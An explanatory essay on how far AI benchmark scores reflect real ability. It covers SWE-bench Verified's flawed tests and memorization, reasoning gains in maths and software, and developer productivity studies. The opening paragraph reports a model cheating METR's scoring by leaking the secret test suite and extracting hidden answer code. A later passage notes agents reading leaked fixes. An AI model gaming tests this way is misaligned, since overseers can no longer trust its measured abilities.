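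Some models go further and try to cheat the scoring. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret test suite. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's abilities depended heavily on how it treated these attempts. Because of such behaviour, passing an automatic check is weaker evidence of ability than it seems.

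In February 2026, OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped create, as a measure of frontier models. Its statement, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, gives two reasons. Engineers reviewed 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that would reject some correct solutions, for example by requiring a function name that wasn't in the bug report. OpenAI also found that leading models from several companies could reproduce official fixes or task details from memory, so the models had probably seen them in training.

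The faults would have lowered scores at first. But the leading model now solves 97% of the full set and fails only about 15 tasks, so it must pass at least 67 of the 82 tasks (59.4% of 138) whose tests reject some correct solutions. A good programmer could guess some of the unstated requirements from the surrounding code, but is unlikely to guess that many, so the simpler explanation is that the model remembers them.

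Memorization probably makes the effect of thinking look smaller than it is, because a model can recall a known fix without deliberating. An older software test might therefore show less benefit from thinking than a new mathematics contest, even if thinking helps equally in both subjects. DeepSeek-V4 was tested on HMMT problems from February 2026, two months before its release, while the bugs in SWE-bench Verified had been public for years. Memorization can't fully explain the smaller gain on software, since thinking also added little on the newer SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. The leak of official fixes that Sun and colleagues found in SWE-bench Pro makes the effect of thinking look larger, because agents at higher effort were more likely to find and read the fixes.

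Higher test scores don't ensure that people work faster, either. In a randomised study from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 20% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools. Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 came out around then and scored well on SWE-bench Verified. The result may no longer hold. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger study that METR started that August, but concludes that its data were unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably excluded many of those it helps most. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't measure working time well when developers ran several agents at once.

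### Do mathematics tests have the same faults?

Mathematics tests share some of these problems. Contest problems and their answers spread across the web within days, and the gap between human and model results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME suggested that models had seen some of the older problems. Scores also have little room left to rise, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.7% on the 2026 contest. Benchmarks in general are often faulty. In October 2026, Epoch AI graded four benchmarks it had reviewed and found three of them flawed (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

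But an AIME answer is a single whole number, which leaves little room for a correct solution to fail or a wrong one to pass. A software test can reject working code because it doesn't use a function name that the task never mentioned. The contest also requires only the number, and nobody has to maintain it afterwards.

Mathematicians need proofs, however, and a model that finds the right answer may not be able to prove it, just as code that passes tests may not satisfy maintainers. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had experts grade full solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the marks and the other reasoning models less than 5%, although such models were scoring well on contests that check only the final number. So the early launch results overstated what reasoning models could do in mathematics too. A few months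 later, AI systems wrote proofs good enough for a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where human judges mark the reasoning.

### Is the real divide between work that is easy and hard to check?

Many researchers would divide tasks differently from the rest of this comparison, by whether a program can score the result. They think reasoning models improve quickly on tasks that a program can score, whether contest problems or bug fixes, and slowly on everything else, because reinforcement learning works only where results can be scored this way.

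A good deal of evidence fits the idea that gains depend on how easily results can be checked. Epoch AI notes that the three measures on which it found faster progress all rely heavily on mathematics and programming, and that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Models do worse when success is harder to define, as seen in Epoch's staff tasks, METR's judgment tasks and Mythos 5's open-ended research. METR's time horizons for agents rose about as fast as its estimates for mathematics, although the mathematics estimates don't measure agents.

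The view explains much less about the effect of thinking itself. Programs can check results on both contest problems and SWE-bench tasks, so that can't explain why thinking multiplied DeepSeek-V4-Pro's odds of success by at least 16 on its mathematics tests but by at most 1.5 on its software tests. Here it seems to matter more whether the prompt contains everything the model needs or the model has to look for it.

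A model can be strong at one kind of work and weaker at another. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch AI's mathematics index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on its software index. Kan and colleagues rank the later GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on GDPx, which includes law and finance, but call it bad at software engineering. OpenAI's agents handled most checks on training runs but failed three-quarters of complex inference coding tasks, even though one can check that code by running it and measuring its speed.

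Hard-to-check skills have also improved. On GDPval, which human experts judge, scores rose from 12.4% for GPT-4o to 70.9% for GPT-5.2. Models went from failing at olympiad proofs to gold-medal scores within months. Their ratings at designing evaluations went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it in a year, but these are only two verbal ratings, so we can't tell whether that progress was slow or fast compared with mathematics. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, according to Newsroom America.

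More kinds of work also become checkable as developers find ways to score tasks that require judgment. Moonshot used a model as judge when it trained Kimi K2 on tool use. The researchers who trained small models to compare research ideas had no rule for recognising a good one, but they could collect pairs of ideas whose results were known, and training on those pairs helped far more than reasoning did. In fields that keep records of how past decisions turned out, models may be held back more by a lack of such training than by a lack of reasoning.

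METR's philosophical arguments could help to distinguish the two explanations. As in a mathematics problem, most of what the model needs is in the text, but no program can derive the right score. Switching thinking off should lower performance sharply if thinking helps whenever the model has the material it needs, but only slightly if it helps mainly where developers could train against a checkable answer.
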